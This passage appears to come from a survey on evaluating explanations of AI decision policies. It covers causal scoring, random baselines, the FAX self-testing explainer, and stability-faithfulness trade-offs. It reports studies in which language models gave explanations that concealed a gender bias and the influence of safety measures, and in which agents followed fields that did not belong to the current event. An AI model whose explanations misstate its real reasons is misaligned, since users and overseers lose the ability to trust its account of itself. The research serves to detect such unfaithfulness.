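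Suppose a self-driving car brakes at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road, and either alone would have made it brake.

| Light | Pedestrian | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Red | In the road | Brake |
| Green | In the road | Brake |
| Red | Absent | Brake |
| Green | Absent | Drive on |

Turning the light green does not change the decision, and neither does removing the pedestrian. Both features have a relevance of 0, so a test that edits one feature at a time rejects two correct reasons.

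Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, use a definition of cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that solves this problem. It lets the investigator edit some other features, the witness set, along with the one under test. The red light counts as a cause if some witness set meets two conditions:

- Changing the light and the witness set together changes the action.
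- Changing all or part of the witness set, while the light stays red, does not change the action.

The light and the pedestrian are each a suitable witness set for the other, so both are causes. The condition that the light stays red excludes irrelevant features. For example, the car also drives on if someone changes its colour, the light and the pedestrian at once. But it would have driven on without the colour change, so the colour isn't a cause.

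The definition comes with a score:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + number of features in the witness set)

A feature scores 1 if changing it alone changes the action. The light and the pedestrian each score 1/2, because changing either one changes the action only if one other feature changes too. With a third sufficient cause, each would score 1/3.

Finding witness sets takes many queries. A state with 104 features, as in the Crafter experiments described below, has 5,356 pairs of features but about 2 × 10³¹ possible sets, so it is often practical to test every pair but not every set. When an explanation gives several reasons, a first check that takes few queries is to edit all of them together as well as one at a time.

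Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, averages over many witness sets and values instead of reporting only the smallest set. This lowers the scores. In the braking example, each cause gets 1/8 instead of 1/2, so the scores are useful for ranking causes but shouldn't be read as shares of the blame. For large problems, the algorithm samples sets at random. The researchers prove that sampling never labels a feature as a cause when it isn't one, but it can miss a real cause. The chance of that is at most (1 − score)ⁿ after n samples, or about 7% for a score of 1/8 and 20 samples.

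The result can depend on which version of the definition is used. Halpern and Pearl's original version required only that changing the whole witness set leave the action unchanged, while the updated version above requires this for every subset of it. Nashed and colleagues applied both to 60 random states of the taxi problem, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.39. The original version's scores correlated more strongly, at 0.71, with Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. Two careful investigators could therefore rank the reasons for the same action differently, so they should say which version they used.

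Nashed and colleagues also asked about 200 people to rank explanations of a simulated car's manoeuvres, all written from the same template. People preferred explanations from causal analysis to those from older rules of thumb. For one lane change, the explanation from an older method included only the fact that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision there was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Participants ranked the explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car, so the rankings are evidence of the explanations' appeal more than their accuracy.

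### When almost any edit changes the action

The opposite problem arises with erratic policies. The half-trained taxi that drove north, away from its passenger, changed its action after every one-step edit, so any feature an explainer names will pass a test made of such edits. Even the passenger's destination will pass, though it shouldn't matter before the pickup. A high relevance score is therefore weak evidence until the investigator knows how other features score.

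Basu and Chakraborty's random baselines can be adapted to state edits by editing the named features, then editing the same number of randomly chosen ones and comparing the scores. For the trained taxi's decision to pick up the passenger, counting only edits that can arise in play, the taxi's position and the passenger's location each score 1 and the destination scores 0. Naming a feature at random would therefore score 0.67 on average, so an explanation that names the passenger's location beats the baseline by only 0.33, despite its perfect score.

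In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, the highlighted words did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and highlighting method, a failure they could detect only by comparing with random words. In nine of the 18, however, the win rate was between 45% and 50%, only slightly worse than random. Most of the 18 came from a gradient-based method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word and often picked words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

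*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) builds the comparison into its score. The paper tests language-model agents that choose among six actions, such as "option A", "veto" and "defer". Each prompt contains fields such as reasons, memories and constraints, and one field should decide the action.

binding = share of decisive edits that produce the correct new action − share of irrelevant edits that change the action

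A policy that changes its action after every edit can score at most 0, however sensitive it is to the decisive field. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly in 99.8% of cases with the full prompt and in 3.7% when Jia removed only the decisive field.

GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max were right every time when they saw only the decisive field, but this is less impressive than it looks because the field contained a code for the correct action. More worryingly, when a field belonged to a different event, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it in 95.8% of cases and Qwen3-Max in 53.3%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event cut both figures to 3.3%. An agent can thus depend strongly on a field it should have ignored, and an explanation that names the field would be faithful even though the decision was bad.

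Jia also tested whether binding predicts success on a more realistic task, in which six models had to find the file responsible for each of 300 software issues but did not have to fix the issues. A statistical model using confidence, answer consistency and similar measures ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the binding score raised this to 93.5%.

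Jia's formula requires the correct new action in advance. Nobody knows the correct action for a trained game-playing policy after an edit, so the prediction has to come from the explanation. "The taxi picks up because the passenger is here" implies that moving the passenger will change the action and that changing the destination won't, and both predictions are easy to check.

### Testing the claims before the reader sees them

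In FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI), a system by Kim and colleagues, a language model plans which tools it needs, runs them and drafts an explanation. It then tests the draft with state edits and writes a final version.

FAX has four tools: SHAP; HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out the most important moments of an episode; MACE, which searches for small changes to the state that alter the decision; and a state editor, which runs the policy on any edit the model requests. During testing, the model can use only MACE and the state editor, because their results come from running the policy itself. SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS can suggest a reason for a decision but can't confirm it.

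The model breaks the draft into separate claims, such as that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it gave priority to gathering iron. For each doubtful claim it plans up to three tests. It writes down the edit, the action to expect if the claim is true, and the result that would count against it. In this example it might remove the iron from the state. The claim then gets one of three labels:

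| Label | Result of the test | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | The policy acts as the claim predicts | It can stay |
| Refuted | The policy contradicts the claim, for example by acting the same without the supposed cause | The model removes or rewrites it |
| Inconclusive | The edit is invalid or the result ambiguous | The model omits it or expresses doubt |

The labels can be wrong if the edits are poorly chosen. The model would refute both the red light and the pedestrian if it tested them separately, and it would corroborate a false reason if it tested the corner by moving only the taxi. Kim and colleagues instruct the model to isolate variables and control for other explanations, but this works only if the model identifies the right alternative.

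### How much did testing help?

Kim and colleagues measured the benefit on the 41 Crafter scenarios in their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. Each scenario contains a question about one of three policies trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one is a pacifist that loses points for attacking monsters. Two of these policies can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain them. The questions cover why the policy took an action, what it would do after a change, when it would take a given action, and what it plans to do next.

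The score is again the share of an explanation's five predictions that the policy's actions confirm. The evaluating language model chooses the tests but doesn't determine the results. The figures are averages over three runs, and usage is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
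| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | – |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 506 |
| Free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 5,958 |
| FAX without testing | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 14,855 |
| FAX with reflection instead of testing | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 | – |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 38,663 |

Fluency was close to the maximum for every method that writes prose. Giving the model tools made little difference unless it had to test its claims.

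The most informative comparison is with reflection, in which the model reconsidered and rewrote its draft without running any tests. Kim and colleagues scored both versions and the unrevised drafts in a single evaluation. FAX scored 0.40, while reflection scored 0.18, the same as the drafts. FAX did better on 34 of the 41 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.28. The 0.22 gap is a fairer estimate of what testing adds than the 0.28 in the table, because the two scores in the table come from different evaluations.

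The score may still overstate how well FAX performs, because the system and the evaluator use the same state editor. If FAX empties the inventory and finds that the policy then gathers wood, its explanation can include that result, and the evaluator can propose the same edit. The prediction will be correct but will only repeat a known result. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues reduced the weight of such copied edits to 0.3, but they describe no similar discount for Crafter. They also acknowledge that they didn't test an agent with the same number of extra queries but no specific claims to check. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more facts about the policy rather than from removing false claims.

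Even with this possible advantage, more than half of the predictions made from FAX's explanations were wrong. FAX scored highest on "why" questions (0.54) and lowest on questions about when the policy would take an action (0.35). With a smaller evaluator, Qwen3-8B, its score fell to 0.28, but it still ranked first, ahead of the dashboard (0.17). The absolute scores depend heavily on the evaluator, so they aren't comparable across studies.

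The researchers list other limits. The same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote and evaluated the explanations, and the smaller evaluator belongs to the same family. No people took part. FAX needs a policy it can query and a state it can edit, and it used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the version without testing. That token use seems acceptable for investigating an accident, but perhaps not for explaining every move.

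### A good score without looking at the model

Kim and colleagues' experiment on tabular data shows how prior knowledge can be mistaken for faithfulness. They explained classifiers that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. They scored each explanation on whether it implied the right direction of change in the classifier's predicted probability after an edit, so guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the classifier scored 0.74, higher than FAX at 0.70. The language model had presumably learned that high glucose suggests diabetes, as had the classifier.

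The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature (glucose, the number of previous crimes, or the loan amount) and retrained the classifier. FAX's score stayed about the same, at 0.71. The model without tools scored lower than before, but the paper reports its new score inconsistently, as 0.68 in the text and 0.60 in the tables. The scores for the three datasets in the full table average 0.63.

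All three figures support the idea that the model had relied on prior knowledge, but the evidence is uneven. The fall came mainly from the reoffending data, where the score dropped from 0.78 to either 0.54 (in the text) or 0.44 (in the table). On the diabetes data it rose from 0.71 to 0.79, even though the classifier could no longer use glucose. Unlike FAX, the model without tools also never received the dataset description. Still, a benchmark needs policies that behave in ways an outsider wouldn't guess, or it will reward explainers that never examine the policy.

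### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can be both the policy and the explainer, giving an answer and then its reasons. State edits work here too, with the question as the state. In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They then swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else.

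| | Original question | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the 54-year-old | 26% | 70% |
| Chose the 26-year-old | 74% | 30% |
| Explanations that cite traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanations that cite age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanations that cite gender | 0% | 0% |

The model preferred the woman both before and after the swap. Gender has a relevance of 0.44 by the formula for random policies, yet no explanation mentioned it. The stated reasons changed to fit the choice, from the younger woman's problem-solving in one explanation to the older woman's experience in another after the swap.

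Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and suggests other values for each.
2. It rewrites the question to change or remove one concept at a time.
3. The model under test answers every version several times.
4. For each concept, the researchers estimate how much the edits shift the answers and how often the explanations cite the concept as an influence.
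5. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two sets of numbers.

They measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. The gender swap produces a shift of 0.42. Suppose the shifts for age and traits were 0.05 and 0.10, and the explanations cited age 67% of the time, traits 84% of the time, and gender never. The correlation between influence and mentions would then be −0.95, because the explanations would cite the weak influences and omit the strong one.

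A correlation over three or four concepts is unreliable, so the researchers use a statistical model that pools information from similar questions. The model assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset. This greatly reduces the number of queries needed, but it could obscure a bias that appears in only a few questions. The correlation also ignores the absolute size of the effects. If no concept has much effect on the answer, tiny differences between the effects can still produce a high or low score.

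Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found explanations that hid the influence of bias, and explanations from all three models hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models' explanations included misleading claims about which evidence had affected their answers.

Matton and colleagues count a missing concept as an implied claim that it had no effect. One could reasonably object to this when the effect is small, since people leave out minor influences when they explain themselves, and an omission isn't a lie. The objection is much weaker in the nursing example, where a feature that none of the explanations mentioned reversed the majority choice. The rewritten questions might also change more than one concept, though swapping two genders is about as clean as such an edit can be.

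The three models are old, so their results may not hold for current ones. Basu and Chakraborty provide newer evidence on the reasoning that models write before they answer. They compared their win rates with results from ERASER, an older benchmark in which reasoning steps pass if removing them hurts the answer or keeping them preserves it. The two methods produced different results in 53 of 120 comparisons, and in 49 of those, the steps passed ERASER but did not clearly beat random ones. On school mathematics problems, the win rate was 56% for Gemini 3 and 42% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

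A low win rate doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because in a calculation where every step matters, removing random steps does as much damage as removing the chosen ones. But these results give no reason to trust a model's account of itself more than an outside explainer's, so both should go through the same tests.

Matton and colleagues argue that users need to know which influences a model's explanations conceal, as well as their overall faithfulness score. An employer who learns that the explanations conceal a preference for women can stop using the model to compare men with women. The score alone would only give the employer a reason to distrust the model in general.

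## Can one explanation satisfy all four criteria?

A single explanation can't always satisfy all four criteria. When a policy switches abruptly from one action to another, no description can stay almost the same across the switch and also let the reader see that the action has changed. Other conflicts are milder and depend on how complicated the policy is or how well the explainer knows it.

### Why stability and action consistency collide

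Suppose an explainer has to meet two demands for every pair of states s and s′:

- Descriptions change by at most K times the change in state: distance(D(s), D(s′)) ≤ K × distance(s, s′).
- Actions change by at most M times the change in description: distance(π(s), π(s′)) ≤ M × distance(D(s), D(s′)).

The first demand is stability, with K as the worst score allowed. The second is a stricter form of action consistency, in which similar descriptions, and not only identical ones, must go with similar actions. Putting the first limit into the second gives

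distance(π(s), π(s′)) ≤ K × M × distance(s, s′)

The policy's action therefore can't change by more than K × M times the change in the state. This bound doesn't depend on the description, so it holds for any wording.

Many policies break the limit. One example is the robot that stops when an obstacle is less than five metres away, if we count two different actions as 1 apart. Obstacles at 4.99 and 5.01 metres are 0.02 metres apart but lead to different actions, so K × M must be at least 50. At 4.999 and 5.001 metres it must be at least 500, and closer pairs raise it without bound, so no finite K and M are large enough. The same is true of any policy that chooses among separate actions on a continuous range of states, unless it always takes the same action. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) includes the underlying proposition that a classifier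 on a continuous box of inputs is continuous only if it gives the same answer everywhere.

On a grid the conflict is weaker, because two different states can't be arbitrarily close. Neighbouring states are 1 apart, so if two of them receive different actions, K × M must be at least 1. The taxi can meet that limit exactly if every action except a pickup counts as the same action. If the explainer writes either "The passenger is here" or "The passenger is not here", the sentences are 0.2 apart by word overlap, so K is 0.2 and M is 5. With two sentences that share no words, K and M are both 1. The first pair looks five times as stable, but the reader has to notice a single "not" to tell a pickup from a drive.

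Explanations that print exact numbers can have perfect ordinary action consistency, because no two states with different actions share a text, and still fail the second demand. "The obstacle is 4.99 metres away" and "The obstacle is 5.01 metres away" are very similar texts for different actions, and a reader who doesn't know about the five-metre limit can't tell which one goes with stopping. This is why the second demand covers similar descriptions as well as identical ones. An explainer with a fixed stock of sentences can't distinguish states by such small changes in text, because any two different sentences are at least some minimum distance apart.

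Policies that return probabilities can avoid the conflict. If the robot's probability of stopping rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the obstacle approaches from six metres to four, it changes by 0.5 per metre, so K × M only has to be at least 0.5.

### Related theorems

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a result in the opposite direction, that smooth models have stable explanations. If the model's output changes by at most L times the change in input, SHAP's scores change by at most 2 × √d × L times the change in input, where d is the number of features. For three features, the limit is about 3.5 × L. A version of the theorem also covers models that respect the limit L for most, but not all, pairs of nearby inputs. For policies with hard switches, the stability guarantee therefore holds with a lower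 probability instead of failing outright.

Khan and colleagues trained the same network with a strong limit on its steepness, a weak limit and no limit, and the strong limit produced the most stable explanations. They also used their theorems to predict the minimum stability for 84 combinations of dataset, model and explainer. The measured stability was above the predicted minimum every time, by between 0.003 and 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the predictions held but were often far too low.

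An explainer can be unstable even when the model is smooth. Khan and colleagues point to a version of LIME, another method that scores features, which sorts each feature's values into bins. Inputs in the same bin get identical explanations, but two arbitrarily close inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different ones. A template that switches from "slow" to "fast" at one metre per second has the same fault. Because the explainer causes this instability, a better explainer could remove it.

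Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that stability can also conflict with causal relevance. They study explanations for people who want a different decision. Such an explanation has to point to a change the person can make that would produce the decision they want. In one of their examples, a website rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness.

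In a simplified version, let x be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose the site accepts a picture if x ≥ 1 or x ≤ −1, and the user can change x by at most 1.

- At x = 0.1, only lightening the background works.
- At x = −0.1, only darkening it works.
- At x = 0, either works.

Now suppose the explanation is a number that is positive for "lighten" and negative for "darken". If it changes continuously, it must be zero at x = 0, so it gives the user no advice there, even though either change would work. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any measure of what the user wants there is a model with a continuous score for which no continuous explanation method always gives advice that works.

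One of their workarounds is to allow several answers at once, which is easy in text because a sentence can include "lighten or darken". The wording still changes along the way, but the user always gets advice that works.

### Four extreme texts for the taxi

The table scores four texts for the case where the trained taxi is at R and the passenger is waiting there to go to Y. Seven of the nine neighbouring states can arise in play; in the other two, the passenger is already at the destination. Of those seven, the taxi still picks up the passenger in the two that change the destination, but not in the other five.

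The text distance applies the word-overlap formula to claims instead of words. The action consistency scores come from the eight taxi states worked through by hand earlier.

| Text | Average change, all 7 neighbours | Average change, 2 neighbours with the same action | True claims | Relevant facts included | Action consistency | Causal relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The taxi is on the grid" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | Nothing to edit |
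| "The taxi is on R, the passenger is on R and the destination is Y" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "The taxi picks up because it chose to" | 0.71 | 0 | No claims | 0 | 1.00 | Nothing to edit |
| "The passenger is waiting on this square" | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The constant sentence never changes and is always true, so it scores well on stability and on a check for false claims. It does badly on the other measures. It omits the one fact that matters, its action consistency is the lowest any explainer can get on these states, and no edit can take the taxi off the grid.

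The full readout contains three claims, and every one-step change replaces one of them, so the old and new texts share two of four distinct claims, which gives 0.50. All its claims are true, and a reader can work out from them that the taxi and passenger are together. Its perfect action consistency is uninformative because no two states have the same readout. Its weakness shows in its causal relevance, which averages 0.67, no better than naming a feature at random. It also shows in its stability among neighbours with the same action, because the text changes with the destination but the decision doesn't.

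The explanation that only restates the action changes in the same five of the seven neighbours where the action changes. It therefore scores perfectly on stability among same-action neighbours and on action consistency, and an investigator who used only those two criteria would approve it. But it fails on fit because it makes no claim about the state that could be checked, and on causal relevance because it names no feature that could be edited.

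The decisive reason also changes in five of the seven neighbours, because moving the taxi or the passenger makes the pickup sentence false and the policy no longer chooses pickup. Keeping the sentence in those neighbours would improve stability but reduce fit. Action consistency is perfect for the pickup sentence, but the overall score is only 0.69 because the opposite sentence, "The passenger is somewhere else", covers drives in three directions.

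### Coverage, relevance and length

An explanation can't mention everything in the state and also mention only what matters. States in the survival game Crafter have 104 features. If a decision depends on three of them, an explanation listing all 104 has an average relevance of at most 0.03, while one naming only those three covers just 3% of the state. The conflict disappears if coverage counts only the facts that affect the decision, because an explanation naming exactly those three then gets the maximum score on both criteria.

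In practice, an explainer is rarely sure which features change the outcome. It can include the doubtful ones and risk lower relevance, or leave them out and risk lower coverage. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) reviews the formulas for scoring explanations and suggests that the better choice depends on the reader. A loan applicant or a heart patient will act on the list, so every feature on it should change the outcome. A scientist studying how proteins interact may prefer a longer list, since an expert can discard false entries but can't recover a missing one.

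Action consistency also conflicts with brevity. An explanation made of k yes/no claims can separate at most 2ᵏ groups of states, so perfect consistency for the taxi's six actions takes at least three claims. How many more it needs depends on the policy. Whether the taxi should drive south depends on its location, its destination and the walls in its way. If a policy chose an arbitrary action in each of 500 states, no description much shorter than the full state could be consistent. At the other extreme, Subhash and colleagues note that a model simple enough to read is its own explanation, in which case the two criteria don't conflict. For policies between these extremes, they describe effective complexity, the smallest number of features that keeps the error within a limit the investigator sets.

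Readability can conflict with accuracy in smaller ways too, as with Terra and colleagues' thresholds, where fewer duplicated conditions meant a slightly lower F1.

Even two measures of the same criterion can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The measures test sufficiency, necessity, and how well numerical weights predict changes in the model's output.

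Suppose a robot stops if its battery is low and a charger is near, or if a door is closed and the robot has no key. Suppose also that all four conditions are true when it stops.

| Explanation | Would these facts alone stop the robot? | Would the robot carry on if both changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is low and a charger is near | Yes | No, because of the door |
| The battery is low and the door is closed | No | Yes |

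The first explanation does better on sufficiency and the second on necessity. Naming all four facts satisfies both tests but doubles the length. This conflict comes from the policy. It doesn't arise for the taxi's pickup, where sharing a square with the passenger is both necessary and sufficient.

### What studies of numerical scores found

Most research on these trade-offs concerns explanations that give each feature a numerical weight. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the stability of the weights depends on the stability of the model. If the model is stable, its explanations can be stable without becoming less faithful. If it isn't, averaging the model over nearby inputs makes the explanations strictly more stable, but they may become less faithful to the original model. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, a method that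 averages a model's gradients over random variations of the input, and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network.

*On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) describes how simplifying an explanation of an image classifier can make it less faithful. SmoothGrad simplifies the explanation by removing the fine, grainy detail that the network relies on.

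Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing could improve stability and faithfulness together, and Subhash and colleagues also conclude that the two don't always conflict. The results are likely mixed because gradients often vary more than the model does. Averaging removes this extra variation before it starts to erase real features of the model.

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user set the balance directly. They turn each property into a loss, a number that should be as small as possible:

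- Faithfulness: the squared difference between the weights and the model's gradient.
- Robustness: the squared difference between the weights given to different inputs.
- Smoothness: the squared difference between the weights given to similar features of one input.
- Complexity: the sum of the sizes of the weights.

The user decides how much each loss counts, and a program finds the weights with the smallest total. A small example shows what it does. Suppose a model has one feature, and its gradient is 1 at one input and 5 at another. These are the results for the first two losses (the robustness formula counts each pair of inputs twice):

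| Priority | Weights | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 1 and 5 | 0 | 32 |
| Both equally | 2.6 and 3.4 | 5.12 | 1.28 |
| Robustness only | 3 and 3 | 8 | 0 |

Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that search for good combinations of properties, using eight mathematical functions and a grid of a million points. For most functions, only their method covered the full range of best compromises. SmoothGrad has a setting for how widely it averages. Raising it should make explanations more robust, but on a cubic function it only made them less faithful. On an exponential function, changing the setting could make explanations both less faithful and less robust. The comparison favours the researchers' method, which minimises the same losses they used for scoring. On small problems, their method took about 0.00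 seconds per setting, compared with 0.39 for SmoothGrad and 33 to 41 for the two search methods.

Another of their results, which matters more for text, compares which feature of a cubic function came out as most important under different priorities. Agreement was 0.85 between trade-off settings of 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.78 between 0.1 and 0.9, where 1 means complete agreement. They present these figures as high, but the figures suggest that a user who changed only the priorities would have seen a different feature named as most important for about a fifth of the inputs.

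Tadesse and colleagues also state that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the function is linear, but by their formulas, even a linear function isn't enough. For 3x + y, weights of 3 and 1 are perfectly faithful and robust, but their complexity is 4, and weights of zero would be simpler.

These studies show that the conflict exists, but their numbers don't apply to explanations written as sentences. A program can set a weight to 2.6, but no sentence lies partway between "The passenger is here" and "The passenger is somewhere else". Writers can compromise in other ways, such as using vaguer words or adding conditions. But a sentence can also state a threshold or limit the cases it covers, which a single weight can't do.

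### Handling the boundary

Scoring stability only among states with the same action, as Bhatt and colleagues do, removes the conflict. The distance between actions is then 0 for every pair, so the last line of the derivation holds for any K and M. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) support this principle, arguing that a faithful explanation should reflect a model's jumps and that scores should have to be stable only where the model is. Subhash and colleagues likewise recommend making explanations as stable as possible subject to a minimum level of faithfulness, because without that minimum the explanation also ignores small changes that alter the prediction.

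This remedy does not score the boundary itself, so a second number should measure how often the description also changes among neighbours that receive a different action. The taxi's decisive reason scores 5 out of 5, and the constant sentence scores 0 out of 5.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a related test for text called robustness equivalence, which Wiegreffe and others proposed for models that produce an answer and an explanation together. Researchers add growing amounts of noise to the input and check whether the answers and explanations become unstable at the same noise levels. The test doesn't penalize explanations for being as unstable as the model. However, it compares only overall rates, so it could miss a case where noise changes the answer for a tenth of the inputs and spoils the explanation for a different tenth.

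Another remedy is to state the decision boundary in the explanation. "The robot stopped because the obstacle was 4.9 metres away, just inside its five-metre limit" shows that the decision was close. If the obstacle were 5.1 metres away, only the action, the distance and the side of the limit would need to change in the sentence. An investigator can also test the stated limit by moving the obstacle.

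An explainer can go further and state the whole rule: "The robot stops for obstacles less than five metres away and otherwise drives on." This text is true on both sides of the boundary, so it never has to change. The derivation doesn't apply here because the reader predicts the action from the text and the state together, while the second demand was for the text alone to be enough. The usual action consistency score also measures prediction from the text alone, so a rule repeated for every state scores no better than any other fixed sentence, even if it predicts every action correctly. For rules, the better test is how well someone who knows the state can predict the action.

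Stating the limits of a claim also helps when a feature's effect reverses. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a detector for readings far from zero. Its estimated probability of an anomaly is 0.56 at a reading of −0.5, 0.50 at 0 and 0.73 at 1. The explanation "A higher reading makes an alarm less likely" is therefore correct only up to zero, and it can include that limit.

These additions make explanations longer. A policy with many features can have many boundaries near a single state, so the explainer has to choose which to mention. The nearest one that can arise in practice seems a sensible default.

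Lee and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that robust interpretations may ultimately lead to faithful ones. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "This neuron detects men" fit that data equally well, and only different data can show which is right. This kind of robustness is compatible with hard switches because it requires a claim to stay true in new cases but doesn't require descriptions of neighbouring states to match.

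### Four scores or one?

A single total can be misleading, as the taxi example shows, although it would make explainers easy to rank. The total here is the unweighted average of stability, true claims, action consistency and causal relevance. Stability is 1 minus the average text change, so that higher is better, and "no claims" and "nothing to edit" count as 0.

| Text | Total, using all 7 neighbours for stability | Total, using the 2 same-action neighbours |
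|---|---|---|
| Constant sentence | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Full readout | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Restated action | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Decisive reason | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The full readout beats the decisive reason under one definition of stability and clearly loses under the other, but someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell why. Different weights could also change which explanation wins. Tadesse and colleagues' weighted total is less open to this objection because they use it to generate explanations and let the user choose the weights.

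Experiments on image classifiers also support separate scores. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to stop models from relying on shortcuts, such as an image's background. One method could make the model more robust and more focused on the foreground while making its explanations less faithful. The paper therefore treats faithfulness as a separate axis that cannot be inferred from robustness or plausibility.

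An investigator who has to choose one explanation can first set minimum standards, for example by rejecting any that makes a false claim or scores no better than chance on relevance. The remaining explanations will often rank differently on different criteria, and the choice then depends on what the explanation is for.

| Use | Put first | Give up if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Causal relevance, and text that changes at the boundary | Brevity |
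| Explaining a decision to a lay user | True claims, brevity, and stability among states with the same action | Minor influences |
| Audit | Causal relevance and action consistency across many states, including the worst cases | Brevity |

These priorities are a starting point, and there is little evidence for them. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people checking a model against regulations did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, while people predicting a model's behaviour in new cases did better with robust explanations. For detecting bias, they rank smoothness above faithfulness in one table but elsewhere call a more faithful explanation essential.

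An audit also has to follow the rules of its setting. In the United States, lenders who refuse someone credit must tell them the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and concluded that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. They advise auditors to justify a measure by the explanation's claims about the model, the institution's rules and the purpose of the disclosure. Auditors should also choose their measures before they see any scores, since a lender that could choose afterwards could pick whichever measure gave its explanations the best scores.

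## Do high scores mean that an explanation is good?

Choosing the measures in advance stops a lender from picking a favorable one later, but it doesn't help if a measure scores wrong explanations as highly as right ones. Researchers can check for this by testing the measure on explanations already known to be right or wrong. This is difficult because nobody knows the real reasons behind most of a neural network's decisions, so researchers have to build cases where the reasons are known.

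### Trying a metric on explanations known to be wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) build such cases in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing the facts that a language model works with. One question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and the answer is 2. They edit the model so that it treats a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. It should still answer 2, but for a different reason, so there are now two possible explanations of the same answer:

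- The countertop and the kiwifruit are fruits.
- The grape and the kiwifruit are fruits.

The grape explanation is true of the world but wrong about the edited model, so a good metric should score the countertop explanation higher. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly, and guessing would score 0.5.

They tried this on four tasks (checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions) with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The last column below averages the eight combinations of task and model.

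| Metric | What it does | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots and measures the effect on the answer | 0.56 to 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Early answering | Keeps only the first third of the explanation | 0.44 to 0.86 | 0.65 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.56 |
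| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | The same | 0.32 to 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the reasoning | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.39 to 0.56 | 0.48 |

Only the filler tokens metric beat chance significantly in every combination. Several of the other metrics are in common use, but judging by these results, a high score on them is very weak evidence that an explanation is good.

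Simulatability does very poorly in this test because both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so a reader of either one will predict 2. A test in which readers predict the model's answers to changed inputs could distinguish the two. If "chair" replaces "grape", the countertop explanation implies that the edited model will still answer 2, while the grape explanation implies that it will answer 1.

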